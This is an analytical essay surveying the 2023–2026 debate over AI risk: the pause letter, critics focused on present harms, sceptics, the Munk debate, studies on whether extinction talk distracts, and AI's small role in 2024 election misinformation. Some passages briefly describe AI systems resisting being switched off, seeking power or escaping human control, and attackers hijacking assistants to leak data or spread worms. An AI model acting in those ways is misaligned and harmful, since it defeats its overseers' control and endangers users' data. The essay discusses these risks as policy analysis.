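In *Should we worry more about short-term AI risk or long-term AI risk?*, Marcus wrote that he could "no longer even decide" whether short-term or long-term risk worried him more. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reported that he signed the pause letter but not the later statement on extinction. He did not expect a pause to happen, but signed because he wanted people to speak up together. He would have preferred a temporary ban on wide deployment, with research continuing, until governments had a system like the one for approving medicines. That preference fits his diagnosis, because the harm from an unreliable product depends on how many people use it and what it can reach.

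### Change that outruns adaptation

The *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein thought the speed of change was itself a danger. In a March 2023 column that Nonzero quotes, he wrote that people must either adapt to AI faster or make a "collective, enforceable decision" to slow it down, and that even both might not be enough. Wright agreed, fearing that AI would upset jobs, politics and trust faster than people could change their laws, norms and habits. Each problem might be solvable, but disorder could build up while people worked on solutions. In his worst case, a society in such disorder would lose its chance to control another dangerous technology, such as biotechnology.

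Wright considered this more likely than an AI takeover. It requires no hostile goals or superhuman abilities, only AI systems useful enough for millions of people to adopt quickly. Competition made a voluntary slowdown unlikely. Harari and two technology critics, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, argued that the race for the market "should not set the speed", according to Fortune (2023). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke of a "mismatch" between the pace of AI and that of institutions, Axios reported, while his company hurried out new AI products.

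The senators at the July hearing gave some evidence that institutions were slow. Josh Hawley said Congress had talked a great deal about regulating the largest technology companies but had made "absolutely zero movement" towards meaningful legislation. But Klein and Wright had no measure of how fast a society can adapt, so they could not say what speed of AI progress would be safe. They also tended to treat the release of a model as the moment of disruption. Companies, schools and courts may take years to rely on a new tool, which gives them time to adjust.

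### Where this case parts from the fear of losing control

The case for acting on misuse needs fewer assumptions than the case Bengio and Russell made. Terrorists and fraudsters already exist, so nobody has to predict what goals an AI system will have. Investigators only have to show that a model gives such people significant help, which they can test before an attack. In 2023 the evidence for that help was thin and partly secret, but testing was a clear way to get more.

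The dates were also closer and more precise, though Senator Blumenthal conflated them. He told the witnesses that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away" and that they all agreed. Amodei answered that he estimated two to three years for biological risks and longer, though perhaps not much longer, for truly autonomous models. Bengio's estimate extended to decades.

All three witnesses wanted outside testing and mandatory reporting of serious failures. Amodei proposed filters and secure servers, which would let companies keep building, while Bengio was prepared to ban some training methods. Amodei also wanted the United States to stay ahead of its adversaries, whereas Bengio wanted it to agree on safety rules with China and work with allies so that no single government controlled a superhuman system. Russell, who had visited leading Chinese AI institutions a month earlier, thought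 Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat and that most Chinese systems were inferior copies. If he was right, the United States could have slowed down for longer in 2023, without losing its lead, than Amodei's warning about adversaries implied.

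## Regulate the harms already happening instead of imagined ones

While Bengio, Russell and Amodei wanted rules against what later models might do, some of the pause letter's sharpest critics wanted them against what AI companies were already doing. The letter's first reference was a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on 31 March, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, that the letter's "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the few recommendations they agreed with.

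Their paper's nickname, "Stochastic Parrots", describes language models as programs that string words together by probability without understanding them. The paper argued that these models' biases came from a decision to put speed before safety, according to Time. Gebru, then co-lead of Google's ethical-AI team, lost her job in 2020 after refusing to take her name off the paper. She says Google fired her, but Google says she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, independent of the large technology companies.

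In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, the four authors warned that software built to mimic people convincingly brings "risk of extreme harms", and that developers need to understand its effects in advance. They meant harm that companies cause to society and to particular groups of people.

### Three present harms

Gebru and colleagues named three harms that they thought the letter ignored:

- AI companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to build products that enrich a handful of firms.
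- Synthetic media (text, images and sound that software generates) is spreading rapidly, which reproduces existing oppression and makes information less trustworthy.
- Power is collecting in a few hands, which worsens inequality.

They also listed people who should have a say in AI policy, including workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering AI output, artists whose work companies had used, gig workers, and migrants facing "digital border walls".

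The main advantage of this case over the arguments for a pause is that it doesn't depend on predicting what future models will do. But some of the harms are easier to establish than others. "Data theft" was partly a legal accusation, and in March 2023 courts had not settled whether companies could legally train models on copyrighted work without permission. Border surveillance has little to do with GPT-4, so it is a reason to regulate AI in general but not necessarily frontier models.

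The critics also went too far when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. Its signatories had asked about propaganda and called for watermarking, audits and liability, and Gebru and colleagues had themselves welcomed the watermarking proposal. The critics were right that the letter offered nothing to data workers or artists.

### Who is responsible for what a chatbot does

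The critics objected to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds" because it encourages people to believe that a thinking being wrote a chatbot's answers, so they trust the answers too readily. The phrase also makes the software look responsible for decisions that a company made. Gebru and colleagues wrote that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

Russell treated ChatGPT's false accusation against an Australian mayor as a sign that developers could not control their systems. The critics see the chatbot as a defective product and think the company that sells it should be held responsible for the damage.

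Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still holds that companies inflate what their systems can do. She argues that people who make claims about a model's "capabilities" are extrapolating from its scores on limited tests. A model may only be producing likely next words that its testers interpret as reasoning. She also connects the pursuit of general-purpose systems to the exploitation of data workers, because developers need data about every part of human life to build a machine meant to learn as broadly as a person.

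GPT-4's inflated bar exam percentile supports her warning about tests, but her view has been a poor guide to what later models could do. METR's measurements show AI completing steadily longer tasks, and users who receive working software have evidence of AI's ability beyond test scores. But the argument about responsibility does not depend on AI being weak. A company can be liable for the actions of a very capable system, and arguably should take more care with one.

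### Rules for products already on sale

Gebru and colleagues wrote that it was "indeed time to act", agreeing with the letter's signatories about urgency but not about what to restrict. The table compares their proposals with the likely effect of a six-month pause.

| Harm | What the critics wanted | What a six-month pause would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited workers and taken data | Disclosure of training data and model designs, and rules against exploitative labour practices | Nothing for data that companies had already taken or for workers on existing products |
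| Synthetic media | A way for people to know whenever they encounter it, and builders who answer for what their products generate | Nothing for products already on the market |
| Concentrated power | Rules that protect people's rights, and a say for those whom AI affects most | Little, since the same companies would have owned the leading models |

These demands were in some ways stricter than a pause. A disclosure rule would have required OpenAI to reveal GPT-4's training data and design, and the rules would have had no end date. Like Russell, the critics placed the burden of making tools safe on the companies that build them.

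However, the rules would have done little to prevent the loss of control that Bengio feared, because a company that disclosed its data, treated its workers properly and accepted liability could still have trained a model of any size. Some would also have been hard to enforce, since a fraudster can remove a label and a victim may struggle to prove which model produced a fake. Publishing model designs could help the rivals and thieves whom Amodei wanted to keep out.

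Gebru does not think the industry has reformed itself. In a 2026 interview with Scientific American (*Timnit Gebru*), she called her field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said researchers were still neglecting basic practices such as transparency and proper documentation.

### The distraction argument

Gebru and colleagues also thought it was dangerous to let visions of an AI apocalypse distract people from present harms. Many others repeated this argument in 2023. Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Bender wrote that people should worry about the harm companies do in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. The editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to *Big bang, low bar*.

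After a public debate in June 2023, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied to one of the speakers, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had called even discussing extinction a dangerous distraction from bias and misinformation. Byrnes objected that by this logic any problem distracts from any other, so climate change would distract from obesity, and obesity from the attack on the US Capitol. He also argued that present and future problems arise partly from the same cause, which is that people cannot easily inspect how large trained models work.

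The comparison with obesity shows that a worry can be legitimate even when other problems exist. But AI worries can still compete with each other, because the same committee may take up extinction and biased hiring software in the same week, while it will not take up obesity. Byrnes's better point was that the distraction argument assumes extinction is very unlikely. A risk of practically zero would deserve no attention, but if the risk is above 10% over 50 years, as he believed, it deserves attention even if other serious problems then get less.

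The climate campaigner Bill McKibben had reason to fear that AI risk would draw attention away from climate change, but he signed the extinction statement. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped people might deal with one such challenge in time.

### Experiments on the public

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. The researchers ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total. One group read five headlines and short introductions about existential risk. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences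 in writing style would not affect the results.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings of *immediate* harms. A minus sign means less concern, which is what the distraction argument would predict.

| Experiment | Participants | Rating | Change |
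|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 |
| May 2024 | 3,000, half in the US and half in the UK | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 |
| May 2024 | The same | Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.12 |
| June 2024 | The same | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.07 |
| June 2024 | The same | Impact, 1 to 10 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the +0.18 in the table remained statistically significant. The drop of 0.42 came very close to significance but did not recur in the larger June experiment. The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants still considered immediate harms more likely than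 existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of alarming coverage. The first experiment also came after the publicity of 2023, so even the control group had probably heard the claim that AI could cause extinction.

The larger limitation is that a person can rate every risk highly without having to choose among them, whereas a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding and regulatory attention. Hoes also qualified her claim, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025) that discussion of long-term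 risks was "not automatically" reducing alertness to present problems.

### Lawmakers and funders

The evidence about institutions is mixed. Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed in *AI safety on whose terms?* that large companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current products. Britain had also put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models, and three of the four sessions on risk at the Bletchley summit covered subjects related to existential risk. These facts fit the distraction argument, but they do not show that the money or time would otherwise have gone to present harms.

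Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found the argument largely unsupported. They noted that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues also rejected the claim that talk of extinction had caused the investment boom, since ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation for both the talk and the boom. They accepted that some trade-offs could occur. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he is not neutral.

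Funding for work on present harms did not collapse either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.1 million over two years. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Nobody knows how much such groups would have received without the extinction warnings, so the warnings may still have reduced their funding.

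Some lawmakers agreed with the critics. The UK House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears that AI threatens human existence must not distract policymakers, although it would not rule out a catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

The dispute returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned on television that humanity might not survive another five years. Marcus (2026) had signed the pause letter in 2023, but wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant talk of the end of the world had made AI's real harms worse. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) presented the view that insiders who warn of extinction are advertising the importance of their own work. That explanation fits a chief executive seeking investors better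 than people such as Coxon and Hinton, who had left their companies.

Warning about extinction may not even be an effective way to get the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations, which have a practical interest in finding messages that work.

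### Two camps or many

By late 2023 journalists often described a fight between "AI ethics", which cared about present harms, and "AI safety", which cared about extinction. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) argued that sorting people into these rival camps encourages stereotypes and makes cooperation harder, as had happened with climate change and Covid-19. It withheld some of its references to protect individuals, given the sensitivity of the subject.

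They thought the main disagreement was over how likely AI was to escape human control. Both groups distrusted technology companies and worried about competitive pressure and weak accountability. The authors also accepted the critics' point that talk of extinction can help companies attract staff and investors and shape regulation in their favour, even when the academics who raise it are sincere. That is a reason to examine who benefits from a warning, but it doesn't affect whether the warning is true.

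Bender rejected the idea of a "schism" between the groups because the word implies that they had once been united, OODA Loop reported. The history supports her. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, traces the group focused on present harms to research on bias, fairness and the social study of technology, and the group focused on extinction to older worries about controlling machines. The paper, revised in 2024, adds that the groups also differ in their values. People who focus on extinction tend to want to protect the greatest number, including future generations, while people who focus on present harms give priority to those who are already disadvantaged. Better forecasts could narrow disagreement about the risks, but they would not settle this difference in values.

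*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also found that experts shared some of each side's concerns. When asked to choose the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power and 22.1% disinformation. Weapons and cyberattacks were Amodei's main concern, while Gebru and colleagues had named the other two in their statement.

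## The alarm is overstated and a pause is the wrong remedy

The sceptics who opposed a pause disagreed about how powerful AI was or would become. Some thought GPT-4 was far less useful than its exam scores suggested. Others expected AI to become immensely powerful and saw that as a reason to build it faster. Both groups agreed that the evidence for a coming catastrophe was thin and that halting training would do more harm than good.

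### Three fears and three replacements

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded to the pause letter within days, publishing *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They agreed that misinformation, effects on workers and safety were three of the main risks of AI, but thought that in each case the letter described a speculative danger and left out a related problem that was already hurting people.

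| Subject | Fear in the letter | Problem they considered real | Their evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Propagandists flood the internet with machine-written lies | People trust tools that produce plausible text, true or not | CNET found errors in 41 of 77 articles that it had drafted with an automated tool |
| Work | AI makes every job obsolete | AI companies gain power at the expense of workers | People who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour |
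| Safety | Nonhuman minds replace humanity | Attackers hijack AI assistants that have access to data and other software | Users had already made almost every chatbot leak confidential details |

On disinformation, they argued that getting people to see a lie is harder than writing one. Free models that could write such lies had existed for some time, and they knew of no prominent campaign that used them. CNET, a technology news site, is a good example of harm through carelessness rather than propaganda. It published AI-written articles that gave financial advice, and 53% of them contained errors. That figure does not show how serious the errors were or how many a human writer would have made.

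On work, they objected that exams designed for people reveal little about how useful a model would be in a job. They accused the letter's signatories of "criti-hype", meaning criticism that helps advertise a product by exaggerating its power. On safety, they warned that a hacked assistant could expose personal data, shut down systems or spread a worm from one chatbot to another, and that existing models were vulnerable.

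But AI's present problems do not make future ones less likely. If an attacker can turn an assistant against its owner, that is some evidence that its makers do not fully control it. Narayanan and Kapoor expected new abilities and risks to come mostly from connecting models to other software, and the later spread of AI agents supports that prediction. Yet an agent that acts online for hours is closer to what Bengio feared than the chatbots of early 2023 were.

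They wanted product safety and consumer protection rules instead of a moratorium, with different rules for, say, a search engine and a medical tool. They also doubted that anyone could contain a technology so cheap to copy.

### The Munk Debate

Two other sceptics, Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, argued against the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, on 22 June 2023. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton. Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion. The table draws on Karl von Wendt's summary in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Von Wendt described himself as heavily biased towards the motion.

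| Question | Bengio and Tegmark | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will superhuman AI come in the foreseeable future? | Yes; Bengio expected it in 5 to 20 years | Yes, but important elements are missing | No |
| Could malicious people use AI to cause an existential catastrophe? | Yes | No, because good people will have better AI | No, AI will not make existing threats much worse |
| Would a superhuman AI seek power? | Yes | No, engineers will make it docile, and intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate | No, AI has no will of its own |
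| What does taking the risk seriously do? | It lets people prevent the worst | Too much caution stifles innovation | It draws attention from present harms |

LeCun thought AI was about as likely to wipe out humanity as an asteroid, while Tegmark put the risk above 10%. Bengio mentioned a range of 10% to 50%, but later explained that this was the chance of superhuman AI arriving, not of extinction. He got the range from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

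Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion that AI was an existential threat, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers asked for final votes by email. Von Wendt first reported 61% support, but a reader later passed on the official tally of 64%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing against the motion and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Nobody knows how many people answered the email, so such a small shift means little, and nearly two-thirds of those who voted still supported the motion.

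### Where the debaters really disagreed

Steven Byrnes, who supported the motion, thought the speakers had often talked past each other. He pointed out in *Munk AI debate* that the motion mentioned no date or particular kind of AI, but all four speakers kept returning to how soon superhuman AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it. They also shifted from whether the danger existed to what governments should do. Byrnes treated these as separate questions. He thought the risk of extinction was a very big problem, but was weakly against a ban on large training runs.

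LeCun's assurance that engineers would solve the problem caused another confusion, because it held only if engineers did the work. An onlooker can say that fires rarely spread through cities because fire brigades and building codes stop them, but a fire chief who took this as reassurance would stop doing the work that prevents the fires from spreading.

Byrnes traced most of his disagreement with LeCun to one technical belief. LeCun thought he knew, in broad outline, how to build a human-level AI that would obey people. Byrnes thought the same design would produce a system that pursued its own interests with no regard for humanity. If LeCun was right, good people could use obedient AI against anyone who built a dangerous one, but that defense is unavailable if nobody can build an obedient AI.

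To change Mitchell's mind, Byrnes would have tried to persuade her of four things:

- Nobody should be 99% sure that an advance in AI is more than 30 years away.
- Thirty years is still the foreseeable future, since people plan that far ahead for climate change and retirement.
- An AI could understand what people consider right without caring about it, as some human sociopaths do.
- A danger can be real even if nobody has a tested mathematical model of it.

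Later events have supported his first point. LeCun predicted that language models would soon be obsolete, according to one of von Wendt's readers, but the leading systems of late 2026 still rely on them. These systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is hard to reconcile with Mitchell's expectation that AI would remain subhuman for a long time. Byrnes also thought language models were a dead end, so he was right to base his uncertainty about dates on reasons that did not depend on their success. Greater ability does not show whether LeCun was right in his central claim, that engineers can make a superhuman system obey.

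### Andreessen on moral panic

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued against restrictions in an essay his firm published on 6 June 2023. According to SiliconANGLE's *Actually, AI will save the world, not destroy it* (2023), he reasoned that human intelligence had produced science, medicine and modern living standards, so machines that added to it could improve almost everything. He called the fear of AI a moral panic like earlier ones over electric light, cars, radio and the internet.

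Andreessen acknowledged that many of those technologies had caused harm and that a panic could grow from a legitimate concern. His history of technology panics therefore cannot show that the alarm about AI is false. It also leaves out products such as asbestos and leaded petrol, whose critics were right.

Andreessen borrowed an idea from economists who study Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban out of conviction, while bootleggers supported it because they could sell illegal drink. Andreessen thought AI companies would likewise use sincere campaigners to win rules that kept out competitors. Altman had asked for licences a few weeks earlier, which gave this argument some support. But Andreessen also wrote that anyone paid to spread alarm about AI was probably a bootlegger, and a similar test would count against him, since his firm had backed 18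 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to TIME. He conceded that questioning people's motives was not enough, and went on to discuss five risks.

Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill people a "category error". AI is mathematics and code, he wrote, and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". But Bengio's argument about the off switch also applies to machines that are not alive. A chess program protects its king without wanting anything, and it can beat a player whether or not the player thinks it has a goal. Andreessen added that people own and control AI, but the dispute was about whether they could keep control.

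Andreessen also rejected the fear of mass unemployment. He argued that when machines make production cheaper, prices fall, people spend the savings on other things, and businesses hire workers to supply them. Wages rise because each worker produces more. This describes much of economic history well, but it depends on people remaining better or cheaper than machines at some of the new work. Andreessen replied that if AI took all the jobs, prices would fall almost to zero and spending power would soar. He did not explain how people without savings would earn the money to buy even very cheap goods.

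On inequality, he argued that companies get richest by selling to everyone, so competition would spread AI's benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor had drawn the opposite conclusion from the treatment of artists and data workers. The two arguments concern different things, since a company can sell a cheap product to billions of customers and still underpay the people who made it.

Andreessen accepted only one of the five risks, that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He proposed enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence, for example with digital signatures that identify real videos. The threat of prosecution can deter a fraudster, but not a terrorist who is willing to die. Andreessen also gave no reason to expect that defences against a new disease would be ready as quickly as the disease. He considered a Chinese lead in AI a greater danger than any of the five.

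### Asking for a testable claim

Andreessen complained that people who feared extinction could not say what would prove them wrong, or how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. Narayanan and Kapoor made a more careful version of this objection in July 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past cases, by calculating from a reliable theory, or by personal judgement. Insurers can count accidents among similar drivers, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of recorded small asteroid impacts to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor found no comparable record or theory for extinction caused by AI. They concluded that governments could not use estimates of that risk to justify limits on people's freedom.

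This is a strong objection to anyone who offers a precise figure, including LeCun, who had no past cases to support his comparison with asteroids. It is a weaker objection to taking the danger seriously. Byrnes imagined astronomers watching a fleet of alien ships approach the Earth. Nobody could calculate the chance that the aliens would wipe out humanity, but it would be absurd to call it negligible.

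In that story, though, everyone can see the ships. Mitchell objected that nobody had yet seen anything comparable in AI, so the analogy helps only those who already regard current systems as early signs of dangerous ones. Andreessen's question about the danger zone was fair, and Amodei's proposed tests for dangerous abilities partly answered it.

### Strain on regulating use

Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, expected much less from AI than Andreessen did. In May 2023, he wrote in *Kill the Chatbots?* (Strain, 2023) that AI could well turn out to matter as much as web browsers and smartphones have. He thought those who wanted to stop it overestimated how fast it would change the economy and underestimated how much change people had already lived through. Middle-skill jobs accounted for 38% of the hours Americans worked in 1970, and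 that share fell by 15 percentage points over the next half-century, largely because of robots and software.

The example also supports the people he was criticising. Strain wrote that losing those jobs had transformed the Rust Belt and American politics. If a shift over 50 years did that, a faster one could do more damage.

When Strain asked ChatGPT for articles he had written, it listed five that did not exist. He predicted that hospitals, law firms and newspapers would never accept such errors. Lawyers had also told him they could not risk putting confidential information into a chatbot. He noted that businesses generally take longer than people expect to find productive uses for a new technology.

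He argued that a six-month pause would hardly help if the worst fears were justified, and that if they were exaggerated, it could damage American competitiveness or hand the lead to less responsible developers. This argument works well against a pause on its own, but the letter's signatories wanted to use the time to write safety rules and set up outside audits. Even a short delay has some value if it makes later protection more likely.

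Strain wanted governments to regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. He also suggested earnings subsidies and better training for workers. Rules on use suit a hospital or a bank, which regulators can locate and fine, but they do little about a criminal who runs a downloaded model or a laboratory accident before a product exists. Strain expected the right rules to become clearer as the technology matured. That is sensible if early mistakes can be corrected, but Yudkowsky and Bengio feared that the worst mistake could not be corrected. Strain called the chance that AI would wipe out humanity "a tiny one, I suppose", but did not explain why.

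### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor developed the idea of slow adoption in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate invention, innovation and diffusion. The legal review site Jotwell gives an example in which training a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's large economic and social effects to unfold "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*).

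"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity, so its use of "normal" includes important technologies. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around many small motors.

The essay argues that even if GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, this would be weak evidence that it could practise law, because the exam tests knowledge of the subject more than the skills lawyers use with clients and cases. Those skills are much harder to measure on a computer.

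Economists have a related reason to expect slow growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains it with the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The most fragile or hardest-to-replace part of a process limits the whole. A simple formula shows the effect. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

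1 / [(1 − p) + p/s].

Suppose AI can do 40% of a job. If it does that part ten times faster, the whole job goes about 1.6 times faster. If it does that part instantly, the whole job still goes only about 1.7 times faster, because people have to do the other 60%. But if AI can do 90% of the job instantly, the job goes ten times faster. Growth therefore depends less on how quickly AI works than on how much of the work it can do, and that share rises as agents take on longer tasks.

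The pair argued in a September 2025 guide to the essay, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that people confuse having access to AI with using it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included mundane tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

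These figures are good evidence that releasing a model does not immediately transform a profession. The first figure is a less reliable guide to later years, because a single product change can alter a habit that looks stubborn. The use of thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to thinking mode automatically.

The sceptics' doubts about capability have held up less well than their doubts about adoption. In 2023 they were right that exam scores were poor evidence of how well a model could do real work, but an agent that completes a day's programming has done real work. Narayanan and Kapoor have partly accepted this. In May 2026 they and three colleagues criticised Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google had not released the code. Even so, they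 cited the experiment as part of the "mounting evidence" that agents can work for very long periods with little or no human help.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to AI that improves itself. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research. That falls short of a system that redesigns itself without people, but "nowhere close" is now hard to defend. They acknowledged that such a system would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. According to a commenter on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026.

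Their main prediction, however, was that AI's effects would be slow even if its capabilities kept advancing quickly, and the economic data available in 2026 supported it. The journalist Derek Thompson, who rejects their view of AI's dangers, agreed with them about jobs. Their paper *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, lists his reasons: economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable.

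Slow adoption offers much less protection against misuse because, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, an attacker does not have to wait for companies to reorganise. They think society should defend itself by strengthening likely targets, for example by finding flaws in hospital software before criminals do and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They prefer this to limiting what AI companies can release, which would burden firms for harm that other people might cause. They admit that the US government is bad at the coordination and spending their plan requires, so schools, hospitals and power grids could face better-equipped attackers before the defences are ready.

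## Whether AI misinformation did the damage that was forecast

The forecasters of 2023 expected AI to damage politics as well as fill the internet with more falsehoods. Marcus feared it would wreck the 2024 election, and Axios' experts feared that people would no longer be able to tell fact from fiction. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and said AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies".

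False content can do that kind of damage only if someone makes it, people see it, and it changes what they believe or how they vote. Simon and Altay (2025) treat these as separate premises that must all hold in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, their review of the evidence on AI and elections. AI plainly made the first step easier, and many of the forecasts assumed that the other two would follow.

Suppose a forged video reaches a million voters and changes one vote in every thousand, or 1,000 votes in total. It would change the same number if AI cut the cost of making it from $300 to $1. The forger could spend the savings on 299 more videos, but voters have limited time, and the new videos would compete for it with the first one and with everything else voters watch. Simon and Altay accept that extra material could matter more on subjects about which little other information circulates, but voters in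 an election are already overwhelmed with messages.

### The 2024 elections

Kapoor and Narayanan, who had doubted in 2023 that AI-written lies would find an audience, checked that view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They examined every case in *WIRED*'s database of AI-made political content from 2024 elections around the world. They sorted the cases by whether the maker meant to deceive, then estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or voice actor.

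Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no intent to deceive. Candidates used AI to translate speeches, Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. The other 39 were deceptive, but none would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to make by older methods. One video in the database turned out to use a hired actor rather than AI.

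Older methods were also more common than AI. The News Literacy Project, which tracked falsehoods about the American election, found seven times as many "cheap fakes" (material edited or taken out of context without AI) as AI-made items. In Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one. In India, someone took a clip of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi saying that Narendra Modi would not win and cut out the word "not".

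The most famous AI fake of 2024 was a January phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. A New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that an impersonator could have recorded the same message, and that it would work only on someone who believed the president was phoning them personally. Nobody has established how many people it kept from voting. Two of the largest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks were that immigrants were eating pets and that the government was mishandling hurricane relief, and the security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the spread of either.

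The cost comparison is weaker for fakes made in bulk. A presidential campaign can easily spend a few hundred dollars on one video, but someone who wanted a different video for each of 5,000 towns would have to spend that much on every one. Kapoor and Narayanan also made the estimates themselves, to test their own prediction. Still, they showed that the known fakes of 2024 rarely needed AI.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a competing explanation of why so few creators used AI to deceive. Using interviews and other evidence from creators, it found that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations. It rejects the idea that cost, quality and distribution were the main limits. The difference matters for forecasts because limits on voters' attention will probably last, but fear of embarrassment can fade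 once rival campaigns are all doing the same thing.

Simon and Altay concluded from the wider research that the influence of AI on the 2024 elections had been small beside that of politicians who were willing to lie. They relied heavily on studies from before ChatGPT, because these show how hard it is to change votes by any means. Their main examples were:

- a statistical summary of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, which found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate;
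- an experiment that showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect;
- an experiment that removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, with no detectable effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

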